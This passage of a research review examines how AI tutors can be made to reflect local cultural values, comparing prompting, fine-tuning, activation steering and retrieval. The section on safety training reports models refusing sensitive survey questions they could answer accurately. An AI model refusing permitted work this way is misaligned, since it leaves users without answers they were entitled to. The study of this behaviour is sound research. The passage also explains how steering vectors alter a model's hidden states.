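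Such predictions would still be rough. Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models to estimate each society's average rating, so the models did not have to reduce a divided public to a single answer. But the estimated differences between societies were less than half their real size. If two societies rated reading a newspaper in some situation +1 and −1, a typical model would put them less than one point apart. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey at between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

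### Prompts written by software

Better wording might recover some of what these prompts miss. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple hand-written line, "You are a citizen of X", with instructions produced by DSPy, a program that improves prompts automatically. One model proposes instructions, and the model under test answers the ten map questions using each one. DSPy keeps the instructions that give the smallest cultural distance. The researchers tuned the prompts on four-fifths of the countries and tested them on the rest, rotating until every country had been in the test group.

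The table shows the average distances for five open-weight models. The last column gives the results for the setup that did best overall, in which a large model proposed the instructions.

| Model | No country | Hand-written line | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
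| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Optimised prompts did better than the six-word hand-written line on four models, and on Llama 4 they more than halved the remaining distance. On Llama 3.3, the hand-written line did better than any optimised prompt. In most cases, the benefit shrank or disappeared when a small model proposed the instructions. A developer could put the best-performing prompt in a system prompt, but the one that suited Llama 4 did not suit Llama 3.3.

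The optimiser had already seen the ten test questions but not the test countries. The result is therefore good evidence that an optimised prompt carries over from one country to another, but no evidence that it would improve answers to other questions, let alone a lesson plan. Eren and colleagues say that tests on longer documents are still needed.

### Stereotypes and missing knowledge

A few weaknesses could explain most of these results. One is that a model may learn about a country mainly from what people write about it, and people write most about what they find distinctive. This would explain why prompts work well for religion in Jordan and badly for the small differences between Canada and Britain. Eriksson and colleagues found a similar pattern in everyday norms. The models were best at ranking societies on kissing and flirting and much worse on talking or reading a newspaper. The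 researchers suggest that people write more openly about differences over vulgar behaviour.

Stereotypes could also explain why naming Finland in the prompt moved GPT-4o's answers further from Finnish opinion. The model may have relied on a caricature of Finns that was less accurate than its default answers. Tao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Japan may be another example. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a career that parents oppose. Other models rated each reply from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). In nine of the ten countries studied, the advice was more individualist than local survey answers. In Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist, which he attributes to old stereotypes of a group-minded society.

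However, his benchmark rates Japan as far more individualist than the United States (4.07 against 3.52), partly because it counts low religiosity and acceptance of divorce as individualism. A secular society can still value the group, so the models may have been less wrong about Japan than the figures suggest.

Naming an occupation in a prompt can introduce a stereotype. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five open-weight models to answer the map questions as accountants, teachers, nurses and members of more than 200 other occupations. Most answers stayed in the Western part of the map. Answers for occupations in education research and design were far towards self-expression, near Protestant Europe. The curriculum-designer role in ASCD's template might therefore shift a chatbot's values towards northern Europe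 unless the teacher's details about her area counteract it, though nobody has tested the two together.

A prompt may sometimes fail because the model lacks information about a society. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether their models lacked this information or the prompts failed to bring it out. Better wording can help when the prompt is the problem, but missing information has to come from the user, retrieved documents or fine-tuning.

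### Collapse to the most common answer

Models also tend to give a population's most common answer too often. Suppose that 90% of people in one country, 55% in a second and 45% in a third say religion is very important. A model that always gives the majority answer would produce figures of 100%, 100% and 0%. This removes the 35-point difference between the first two countries and widens the 10-point difference between the second and third to 100 points.

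Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) found this loss of variety in models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. When they asked the models to answer as typical people from ten countries, including Ghana, the answers varied much less than those of real respondents. The average for a country-prompted model also fell short of the target country's position on the map.

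To remedy this, the researchers described people's values instead of naming a country. They turned each real respondent's answers to the ten map questions into ten sentences beginning with "You", which together made a persona. The models then answered other survey questions as a sample of these personas, and the researchers averaged the replies. Errors fell for most combinations of model and country, with the largest gains in countries that training data represents poorly, such as Ghana. Personas based on age, gender and education did less well. Adding the person's nationality to a value persona made only a modest difference.

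So the models were better at following stated values than at inferring them from the word "Ghana". This favours giving a model detailed context rather than a country label. A teacher could describe what the families in her class think about a topic, and a ministry could use survey data to write similar descriptions for a larger population.

Even the value personas gave answers that were too uniform, so Abels and colleagues adjusted the probabilities afterwards. If p_k is the probability of answer k and r_k is its number on the scale, the new probability is

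q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k).

A temperature T above 1 spreads the answers out, and β is set to keep the average the same. For example, a model might give the answers on a three-point scale probabilities of 1%, 90% and 9%, for an average of 2.08. With T = 2 and no β correction, these become about 7%, 70% and 22%, and the average rises to 2.15. With the correction, they become 10%, 72% and 18%, and the average stays at 2.08. On real questions, the adjusted spread came much closer to that of human respondents.

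This works for a simulated poll, but a lesson plan has no list of numbered answers to adjust. An AI tutor that assumes every Ghanaian family is typical would still suggest a lesson on brewing beer for a class with several Muslim pupils.

### The language of the prompt

If a model learned about a culture mainly from texts in its language, a question in that language might bring out local values without naming a country. Chinese provides the clearest support for this. *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, from MIT Sloan, summarises experiments by Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang on GPT and on ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Both models' answers emphasised the individual more in English and the group more in Chinese. For an insurance slogan, GPT preferred "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and a version about the family's future in Chinese. Telling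 the models in English to play a Chinese person had a similar effect to prompting them in Chinese.

Other studies find weaker or inconsistent effects. In Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison, using the local language alone made three of the four models slightly worse. Jeripity Venkata found that advice from Claude became a little more collectivist in the user's own language, while Gemini's became a little more individualist and GPT-5.4's hardly changed. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) varied the language of the survey items and the surrounding instructions separately. The system it tested reproduced 29.5 percentage points less of a measured national difference with Arabic items than with English ones, while Arabic instructions had little effect.

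Language is also an imprecise signal of culture because countries share languages. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic version of the everyday-norms survey, and their answers differed. None of the four models Eriksson and colleagues tested reproduced the difference, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. Across 16 societies, prompts in local languages modestly improved the estimates, but the models still understated the differences between societies.

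When a Ghanaian teacher writes in English, the language doesn't indicate the teacher's culture to the model, since people in Lagos and London also write in English. Dagbani would be more distinctive, but models have far less Dagbani text to learn from than Chinese or Arabic.

### Progress with newer models

Cultural prompting became clearly more effective between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In Tao and colleagues' test, it reduced the average distance by 12% for GPT-3, 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 39% for GPT-4. It did not improve further with GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, where the reduction was 35% for both.

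Later studies show no steady gain from newer or larger models either. With the hand-written line, Llama 3.3 came within 0.97 units of the average country, while the newer Llama 4 was 2.01 units away. On everyday norms, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5. It estimated differences between societies at 43% of their real size, compared with 49% for GPT-5, and its average correlation with the survey was 0.24, compared with 0.27. Abels and colleagues found that larger models were no better at following a country prompt, although they tended to make better use of detailed personas.

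None of these studies directly compared GPT-4o with a 2026 model on the same country prompts. The most recent models they cover, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors. But a school system has little reason to assume that the next model will reflect local values better just because it is better at mathematics or programming.

### From survey answers to lessons

Surveys are useful for finding a model's default leaning and checking whether a prompt moves it in the right direction, and they may also be good for comparing models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable choices, on topics that included education and family. Changing the topic, the model's role or the language could shift scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed fairly similar. A ministry choosing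 between suppliers could use such a ranking even if it distrusted the scores.

The ranking also has a weakness, because the order of the two choices was fixed. The answer that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 cases where the researchers could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore rank high under every condition.

Tendencies like this make it risky to interpret a model's survey answers as if a person had given them. Didenko and colleagues cite research on 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires, many of which include pairs of opposed statements. People who agree with one statement tend to disagree with its opposite, which produces correlations of −0.69 to −0.82. The models tended to agree with both, so their correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81.

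The link between a model's answers and its behaviour is also weak. A chatbot might say that children should obey their parents and then encourage a pupil to disobey hers. In another benchmark that Didenko and colleagues describe, the typical correlation between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and its free-text responses to situations was only 0.04. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) points out that ready-made questions mostly draw out abstract attitudes and reveal little about how people balance values in a particular situation.

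Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas ask for advice, so they resemble the use of a school chatbot more closely than survey questions do. The advice was more individualistic than local values by 0.76 points on average and by 1.85 for Nigeria, the only West African country in the study. The exact figures are uncertain, because the two models that rated the replies agreed only moderately and each dilemma was compared with a single survey question. But the advice was too individualistic even when users said where they were from, so the Western default is probably not just a product of questionnaires. As in the survey studies, each request was sent without any conversation history, so none of this work covers long conversations.

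How much this matters depends on the task. A plan for teaching evaporation with sliced okra would be the same whatever values the model expressed about abortion or national pride. Values matter more when an AI tutor writes a story about a disobedient child, advises a teacher on discipline, or answers a girl who asks whether to leave school to help at home.

In such cases, the school may not want a closer match to the national average. NaCCA's lesson plans promote gender equity as a national priority, which suggests that not everyone already agrees with it. A tutor that perfectly reproduced average opinion on women's work could therefore undermine the curriculum, even with a cultural distance of zero.

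## Whether training local values into a model works better

Cultural prompts work unevenly in getting an AI tutor to express the values its developer has chosen, so some researchers change the model itself, which is the deepest form of structural encoding. They can fine-tune it or use activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal calculations while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. Both methods need a set of target values, which most studies take from surveys.

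### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, set out an early recipe that several later studies started from. They doubted that prompts could help with cultures a model had read little about, and they wanted something cheaper than training a model from scratch. Their method has three steps:

1. Researchers pick 50 World Values Survey questions on seven topics, such as religion, security and migration, and pair each question with a culture's average answer.
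2. GPT-4 rewrites each question in several ways, a filter discards rewrites whose meaning has drifted, and GPT-4 suggests synonyms to vary them further. Five rewrites per question and two versions of each rewrite give 500 extra examples.
3. The model trains on the original and rewritten questions, always with the culture's own answer.

For example, the Arabic set, which averages answers from Jordan and Iraq, pairs the claim that men make better political leaders than women with "strongly agree", while the English-language set from the United States pairs it with "disagree". The filter was not very strict and accepted a rewrite that changed making one's parents proud to bringing them "vanity".

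Li and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 for nine cultures, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa, for about $6 each. They tested these on about 60 sets of texts using the F1 score, which combines the share of target texts a model catches with how often its flags are correct. The fine-tuned versions scored 8.1% higher than ordinary GPT-3.5 and about as well as GPT-4. All the models apparently received a one-line prompt naming a language, so the 8.1% is the gain from adding training to a very simple prompt.

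Most of the tests measured whether a model could identify offensive, hateful, toxic or spam text. Recognising an insult takes some knowledge of local norms, but a model can learn to spot Turkish spam without learning anything about Turkish values.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same model

*From Surveys to Narratives*, by Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), compares the two approaches most directly. They repeated the survey training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on the same collection of texts in ten languages. They compared this training with a prompt telling the model that it was a chatbot from a given country and understood its culture. They tried both approaches on the base model, which only continues text, and on the instruction-tuned version, which Meta trained further to follow requests.

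| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | F1, country prompt | F1, survey training | Unusable answers, country prompt | Unusable answers, survey training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23.8 | 27.2 | 20% | 15% |
| Instruction-tuned | 30.0 | 28.0 | 21% | 11% |

Training helped the base model and slightly hurt the instruction-tuned one, the kind used in chatbots. It also made both versions better at answering in the required form. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the base model's gain came largely from following instructions better rather than understanding cultures better. The instruction-tuned model did worse even though it gave half as many unusable answers, so it probably got worse at judging the texts it did answer.

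Survey training also blurred the differences between cultures. If it worked as intended, each version would do best on texts from its own culture. The researchers divided each version's score on its own culture by the best score any version achieved there, then averaged these ratios. For example, if the Korean version scored 30 on Korean texts and the best version scored 40, Korea's ratio would be 0.75. The average for the instruction-tuned Llama was 0.76, so versions trained on other cultures often did better than the local one.

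A high score on this measure is harder to interpret. If training changed nothing, all the versions would perform identically and the average would be a perfect 1. Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.92 after survey training, which could mean either that it kept cultures distinct or that the training hardly affected it.

The researchers also trained Llama on the survey data combined with NormAd, a collection of short situations, each with the local rule that applies, such as how to treat elders at a formal gathering. Llama's F1 score rose to 40.9, nearly 11 points above its score with the country prompt, and its distinctiveness score rose to 0.89. This is the best evidence that training can beat prompting. But the country prompt was a single line, and the comparison did not include a prompt containing the same situations, so the content may have mattered more than the training.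 Adding NormAd changed the F1 scores of Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 by less than a point.

Training on values also affected largely unrelated knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and college subjects, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 45.4 without cultural training and an average of 42.8 after training on the survey. Training on NormAd alone lowered the score to 19.6, probably because the model became worse at following the test's instructions, while training on both NormAd and the survey raised it to 50.4. A school that fine-tuned an AI tutor on local norms would therefore also have to retest the tutor's knowledge of science.

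There seems to be no published test that compares prompting with fine-tuning on the same model for lesson plans or tutoring. Success on surveys is a poor substitute for such a test, partly because models' questionnaire answers are only weakly linked to what they write in free text. Didenko and colleagues also cite research in which the values that models expressed correlated at less than 0.3 with what they did in a donation task.

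### Training for the worst-served groups

A national average can hide groups that a model represents especially badly. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, looked for those groups and trained on them alone. They divided survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, which gave 63 groups with enough people to study. They then had three open models answer 100 times as a member of each group, rating the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10.

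They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which for ten ordered answers is

W = (1/9) × Σₖ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k = 1 to 9.

F(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, and G(k) is the share of the model's answers that are k or lower. Suppose half of a group answers 1, the other half answers 10, and the model always answers 5. F(k) is then 0.5 for every k from 1 to 9, while G(k) is 0 up to 4 and 1 from 5 onwards. Each of the nine differences is 0.5, so W = 0.5.

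Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter model from the Polish group SpeakLeash, did worst on five American groups. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education level, 37% had answered 10, but Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time. Qwen3 4B did worst on five groups of Chinese men. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained each model on its five groups' most common answers to other survey questions, excluding any about religion. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Bielik's training used 1,180 examples and took under 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

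The table shows the average change in the distance from human answers, so a minus sign means an improvement.

| Groups | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese men |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik's fit improved for all five target groups, but the five groups it fit worst after training were all older Chinese people. For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance more than tripled. Czolgowski and Iyasele found no statistically significant change across the 58 untargeted groups as a whole, because gains in Slovakia offset part of the losses in China. Counting every group equally, Bielik's average distance over all 63 rose by about 0.013, so the training slightly worsened the overall fit.

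The researchers think Bielik learned how Americans answer surveys and applied this to religion. The Qwen result suggests a simpler explanation, which is that both models may have learned which numbers were common in the training answers, and not much about either country. Qwen was trained on the answers of Chinese men, most of whom say God matters little to them, yet it moved towards higher numbers, just as Bielik did, though it is hard to tell why from only one test question.

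A Ghanaian developer could face the same problem within one country. Training a tutor on the answers of northern Muslims might improve it for them and make it worse for southern Christians, while the national average hardly changed. Using the most common answer as the training target could also reduce the variety of answers, as country prompts already do.

### Steering a model while it runs

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns the input into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Activation steering changes these numbers directly. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used it to move three small open models around the Inglehart-Welzel map:

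1. They had an AI model write 600 short dilemmas, each with two options at opposite ends of one axis. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change.
2. They ran half of the dilemmas through the model with each option in turn and recorded the hidden states.
3. They subtracted one set of hidden states from the other and averaged the differences. The result is the steering vector, v.
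4. While the model answered the remaining dilemmas, they added a multiple of this vector to the hidden state h in four layers:

h′ = h + αv.

If a hidden state had only two numbers, (2, 5), and the steering vector were (1, −2), then α = 0.3 would change the state to (2.3, 4.4). A larger α changes the state more, and a negative α changes it in the opposite direction.

The vectors contain no information about any country, so the researchers steered the model toward a given country by choosing the α that brought it closest to that country on practice dilemmas. They combined steering with a detailed prompt describing a typical citizen's survey answers. The table gives the resulting cultural distances for two of the four countries they studied.

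| Country and model | No help | Country named | Detailed profile | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Qwen3 4B | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| India, Gemma 3 4B | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| India, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Denmark, Qwen3 4B | 2.08 | 1.98 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| Denmark, Gemma 3 4B | 2.14 | 1.90 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
| Denmark, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

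Naming the country made a statistically significant difference in only one of the 12 combinations of model and country. Steering with a profile did so in 11, although for Gemma and Denmark the profile worked better without steering.

The effects are large, but the comparison favours steering because the researchers tuned its strength for each country and did not tune the prompts. The profiles also appear to contain mistakes. The one for Denmark describes a man who is "Not very happy", although Danes regularly rank near the top of international happiness rankings. The dilemmas are an imperfect measure too. When 65 Vietnamese volunteers answered both the survey questions and matching dilemmas, their two sets of answers were significantly related on six of the ten topics, and the relationship was negative for trust in other people.

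A more basic difficulty is that moving a model along one axis also moves it along the other. Dang and colleagues measured this with the entanglement ratio, the movement along the other axis divided by the movement along the intended one. It averaged between 0.72 and 0.81 for the three models. A developer who moved a tutor one unit towards traditional values would therefore also move it about three-quarters of a unit along the survival to self-expression axis. Since traditional and survival values tend to go together, a tutor made more respectful of religion might also become warier of strangers. Adding a profile reduced Llama's ratio from 0.72 to 0.53 but helped the other two models less.

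The two axes are also correlated among real countries, at 0.47, so some of this entanglement may reflect how human values are related. That would make the model more realistic but no easier to control. NaCCA, for instance, might want a tutor that respects elders and also promotes gender equality. Pushing the model along a single direction could easily miss that combination.

Steering also reduced general accuracy somewhat. Gemma's score on a version of MMLU fell from 61% to 53% with the most disruptive combination of profile and steering, but the profile alone reduced it to 56%, so long cultural prompts can lower accuracy too. A steering vector might make a tutor more deferential to elders, but it can't add facts, such as how people in Bolgatanga dry okra.

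### Answers that safety training holds back

A model sometimes has fairly accurate information about local opinion but refuses to give it, whereas fine-tuning and steering are both based on the assumption that the model's values are wrong. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They focused particularly on 29 questions about subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused to answer 23.9% of these, compared with 12.4% of harmless questions.

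When a model refused, the researchers looked at the probabilities it was assigning to the possible answers at that moment. They scored these probabilities, and the answers that models gave freely, by how close they came to the national average:

score = 1 − |model − national average| / range of the scale.

A model that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 when the national average is 3 scores 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. The withheld answers averaged 0.718 and the freely given ones 0.690. Results from OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers published it at several stages of training, support the same conclusion. Its refusals on the sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%, while the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. Later training apparently taught the model to withhold answers without removing its knowledge of them.

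The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, and the average gap disappeared when the researchers expanded the set to 222 questions. The choice of topics may also explain some of the difference, because the models refused most often on homosexuality, where they were fairly accurate, and answered freely on gender equality, where they were less accurate.

The distinction still helps in choosing between prompting and training. Zahraei and colleagues classed 11 of the 29 questions as cases of withheld knowledge and nine as cases where the model answered readily but wrongly. Asking how an average person in the country would reply recovered some of the withheld answers but also made the replies less varied. For the other nine, the researchers expect only new training data to help. A developer could try a prediction prompt first and train only for what remains. Some refusals may be worth keeping,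 since few schools would want a tutor to repeat a majority view that tolerates domestic violence.

### Does a model share the values of the country that built it?

If models absorbed values from their makers, a country could solve much of the problem by building its own model. In the broadest test of this idea, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to five American and five Chinese models. Each model answered as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages.

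The model's answers for every country clustered around moderate positions, which made India look well represented because its real values are close to the global average. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's real distance from the global average by the model's error for that country. The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany at 1.13. China scored 0.87, Tanzania (the only sub-Saharan African country included) 0.69, and Bangladesh 0.59.

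By this formula, a model that gave the global average for every country would always score 1. The models scored below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, so for most countries their attempts to answer as a local person were less accurate than the global average would have been.

The Chinese models matched American values better than they matched Chinese values, and better than the American models did. Larger models tended to do better, but the best of the ten was GLM-4, a Chinese model with only 9 billion parameters. Countries whose languages make up more of the web tended to score higher, though much of this pattern comes from the United States, which was far ahead on both measures. Newer models have since overtaken all ten.

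Other results also show that origin is a poor guide. In the twelve-model replication, Chinese models landed on the self-expression side of the map. In Czolgowski and Iyasele's test, Qwen did worse on Chinese groups (average distance 0.436) than either of the other models did on any country. It rated God's importance at 7 or 8 for people who mostly answered 1 or 2. Bielik was closer to Slovakia, which stood in for Poland, than to the United States (0.249 against 0.288), but it was closest to China.

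The result for the American model in that study, Gemma 3 12B, is doubtful. The paper reports that the model answered 7 for nearly every group, but also that its average distance from Chinese groups was only 0.199. Chinese respondents averaged 2.8, so constant answers of 7 would have been at least 0.47 away.

### Regional and national models

Deliberate regional training could still work even though a developer's nationality makes no difference. SEA-LION, a family of models from the government-backed programme AI Singapore, is one of the best-known attempts. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* tested Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT, which, as its name shows, AI Singapore adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The regional training was therefore added to whatever values Qwen already had.

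AI Singapore tests the models extensively, but mostly for language and knowledge. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), one test has a model write sentences using particular grammatical features of a Southeast Asian language. Another checks whether it can link culturally related things in that language, and the newest version of this test is no longer multiple-choice. *SEA-HELM* (2025) also describes KALAHI, a test for Filipino developed through a participatory process. Its developers preferred this to "top-down" sources such as national surveys, which they think cannot capture the complexity of a culture.

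Passing these tests does not show whose values a model expresses, and independent studies of models' values or social knowledge are less encouraging. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) compared regional models with surveys of local values and practices, and concluded that even these models lack cultural alignment. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found that a country's own model was sometimes significantly less accurate than foreign models on questions about that society. There seems to be no independent test of whether Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian family of models, is closer to Indonesians' values than a global model.

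The five Arabic-specialised models in Zahraei and colleagues' study had mixed results. ALLaM had the largest gap of all between its refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions, at 37.6 percentage points, but it was better at telling Arab countries apart. When asked in Arabic, it gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries 22.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the models as a whole. Regional training may have taught it about differences between Arab populations, such as Iraqis and Sudanese. GPT-5, a general model, had almost no excess refusals and the highest accuracy on the sensitive questions.

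Didenko and colleagues found in earlier work that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT chose the individualist option in some scenarios and the collectivist option in others, with little in between. Averaging the answers would make such a model look moderate. The researchers' newer benchmark includes both model families but has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether they answer more like Russians than Western models do.

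Models that are better at a local language do not reliably fit local values better. In the study of the Middle East and North Africa, switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the fit by 0.05 on average, and the fit also fell for the Arabic-specialised models. But *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the prompt's language can significantly steer a model towards a country's opinions. The results may differ because of the languages tested, since a model that reads Persian poorly could lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to values.

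An experiment by Yuu Jinnai, which Czolgowski and Iyasele describe, separated the effects of norms and language more clearly. A model fine-tuned on Japanese moral norms written in English did better than one fine-tuned on Western norms written in Japanese. A Ghanaian project could therefore collect examples of local norms in English first and work on Dagbani separately. It would probably have to gather the examples itself, because *LKValues* (2026), a project to align models with Sri Lankan values, notes that few countries in the Global South have surveys designed for this purpose.

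### Cost and upkeep

Access to the model is now a bigger obstacle than computing time. Survey training cost $6 in 2024, targeted training took minutes, and Dang and colleagues' whole steering project used about 18 hours on modest graphics processors. But steering requires control of a model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI do not give their customers, and OpenAI no longer accepts fine-tuning jobs from new customers. GenAITEd Ghana would have to switch to an open model and either run it on its own servers or pay someone else to. Prompts work with both open and closed models.

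The gap widens whenever a stronger base model appears. A team can reuse its examples, but unlike a prompt, an adapter or steering vector fits only the model it was made for. Dang and colleagues had to steer layers 16 to 19 in Qwen and layers 12 to 15 in Gemma. Didenko and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that a direction found in one model works in another. The team would have to train again, then repeat its tests for each group of users, for general knowledge and for refusals.

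The choice of base model can also matter more than the training. In Adilazuarda and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5 trained only on the survey scored 48.1, while Llama trained on both the survey and NormAd scored 40.9.

Trained values should be harder to lose in a long conversation than a user's instructions, but none of these experiments tested whether those values last through one.

Building a national model is a much larger commitment. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, advises that buying can work well with little effort if global companies already support a country's main language, and that building makes more sense for languages and dialects that commercial models handle badly. By this standard, Ghana has a stronger case for training a model in Dagbani or Gurune than for training one to reflect Ghanaian values in English. For laws and official rules, the guide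 suggests that combining a commercial model with controlled retrieval may be safer than relying on what a model has learned.

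## Whether retrieval and standing instructions hold a system to local content

Many classroom tools, including GenAITEd Ghana and the earlier assistant for Ghanaian student teachers, combine a commercial model with retrieval and a system prompt. The structural case succeeds with such tools only if retrieval supplies the local content the model lacks and the system prompt keeps the replies local, whatever the user types and however long the conversation lasts.

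### How retrieval chooses a passage

Before anyone asks a question, the program cuts the documents into short passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It does the same with the teacher's question, q, and compares it with each passage, d:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

The top part multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom part multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. With only two numbers per vector, a question about evaporation might be (3, 4) and a passage about drying okra (4, 3), so their score would be 24/25, or 0.96. A passage about mobile money at (5, 0) would score 0.6 against the same question. Real vectors often have more than a thousand numbers.

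Searching by meaning can miss an exact term, so many programs also search by keyword and merge the two rankings. In a common method called reciprocal rank fusion, a passage receives 1/(60 + its rank) from each search, and the two scores are added. A passage ranked third in both searches gets 2/63, or 0.0317, which is more than the 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, for a passage ranked first by keyword and tenth by meaning. The program adds the top few passages to the model's input, and the model writes an answer.

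Retrieval fails if the store lacks the right document or the search picks the wrong one. The model can also ignore or misread a good passage. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a campus tutor called CourseChat, cites evidence that models often make less use of information in the middle of a long input. It also warns that an answer can include a valid link to a textbook but misinterpret the passage. A student who checked the link would find a real page and might trust the answer more.

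It is hard to tell whether a model has used a textbook when the book matches what the model learned in training. *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Jain, Cui and Chen, 2025) therefore included textbooks with altered content in its tests. If a system repeats a false date from such a book, the date must have come from the book. Ordinary vector search worked well for quick facts. A graph-based method, which stores the links between people, things and ideas in a text, was the most accurate on dense, altered books but used 10 to 20 times the resources. The results on altered books matter for local curricula because retrieval is most useful where the syllabus differs from what the model learned elsewhere.

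### Cultural facts, cultural fit and stereotypes

The most informative test of retrieval for culture comes from Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*. They compared small versions of Gemini, GPT-4o and OLMo with and without retrieval from a store built from four research collections on national cultures, and also tested Gemini with Google search. One set of about 34,000 multiple-choice questions covered food, sport, family and education in ten countries.

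Search helped Gemini with facts. On questions about Ethiopia, its accuracy was 60.3% alone, 62.9% with the best version of the store and 74.2% with search. When asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, Gemini alone picked Real Madrid, but with search it found the right answer, "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club.

The store did less well because it lacked many of the facts. It also had a disproportionate number of entries about the United States, about a quarter in one collection and a fifth in another. On questions about whether behaviour was socially acceptable, the program often retrieved a passage about the right country but the wrong situation, or the right situation but the wrong country. Asking the model to discard irrelevant passages before answering helped only a little.

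In another test, search also made Gemini considerably more likely to choose a nationality that matched a stereotype. The model read a description of someone, such as "a fighter", and had to pick a nationality or answer that it was unsure. Only "unsure" counted as correct.

Finally, the researchers asked Gemini for stories set in the ten countries, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. Neither the store nor search changed the ratings significantly. The result may slightly understate the value of search, because raters marked Gemini down when it summarised what it had found instead of telling a story. Still, more facts did not guarantee a better cultural fit. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues distinguish knowing facts about a culture from writing like someone who has lived in it, and a lesson tool could retrieve the right month for drying okra but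 still write about Bolgatanga as a visitor would.

Results from other tests vary on how much retrieval improves even factual accuracy. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) used a graph of linked facts to cut a model's errors on multiple-choice questions about Latin America by 72%, which would reduce 30 errors per 100 questions to about eight. A graph designed with the test in mind cut errors by 78%, and ordinary retrieval cut them by slightly more.

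By contrast, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MSQA* that retrieval gave limited and uneven gains on 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 languages. The questions required short written answers, so a model could not pick the most likely option from a list.

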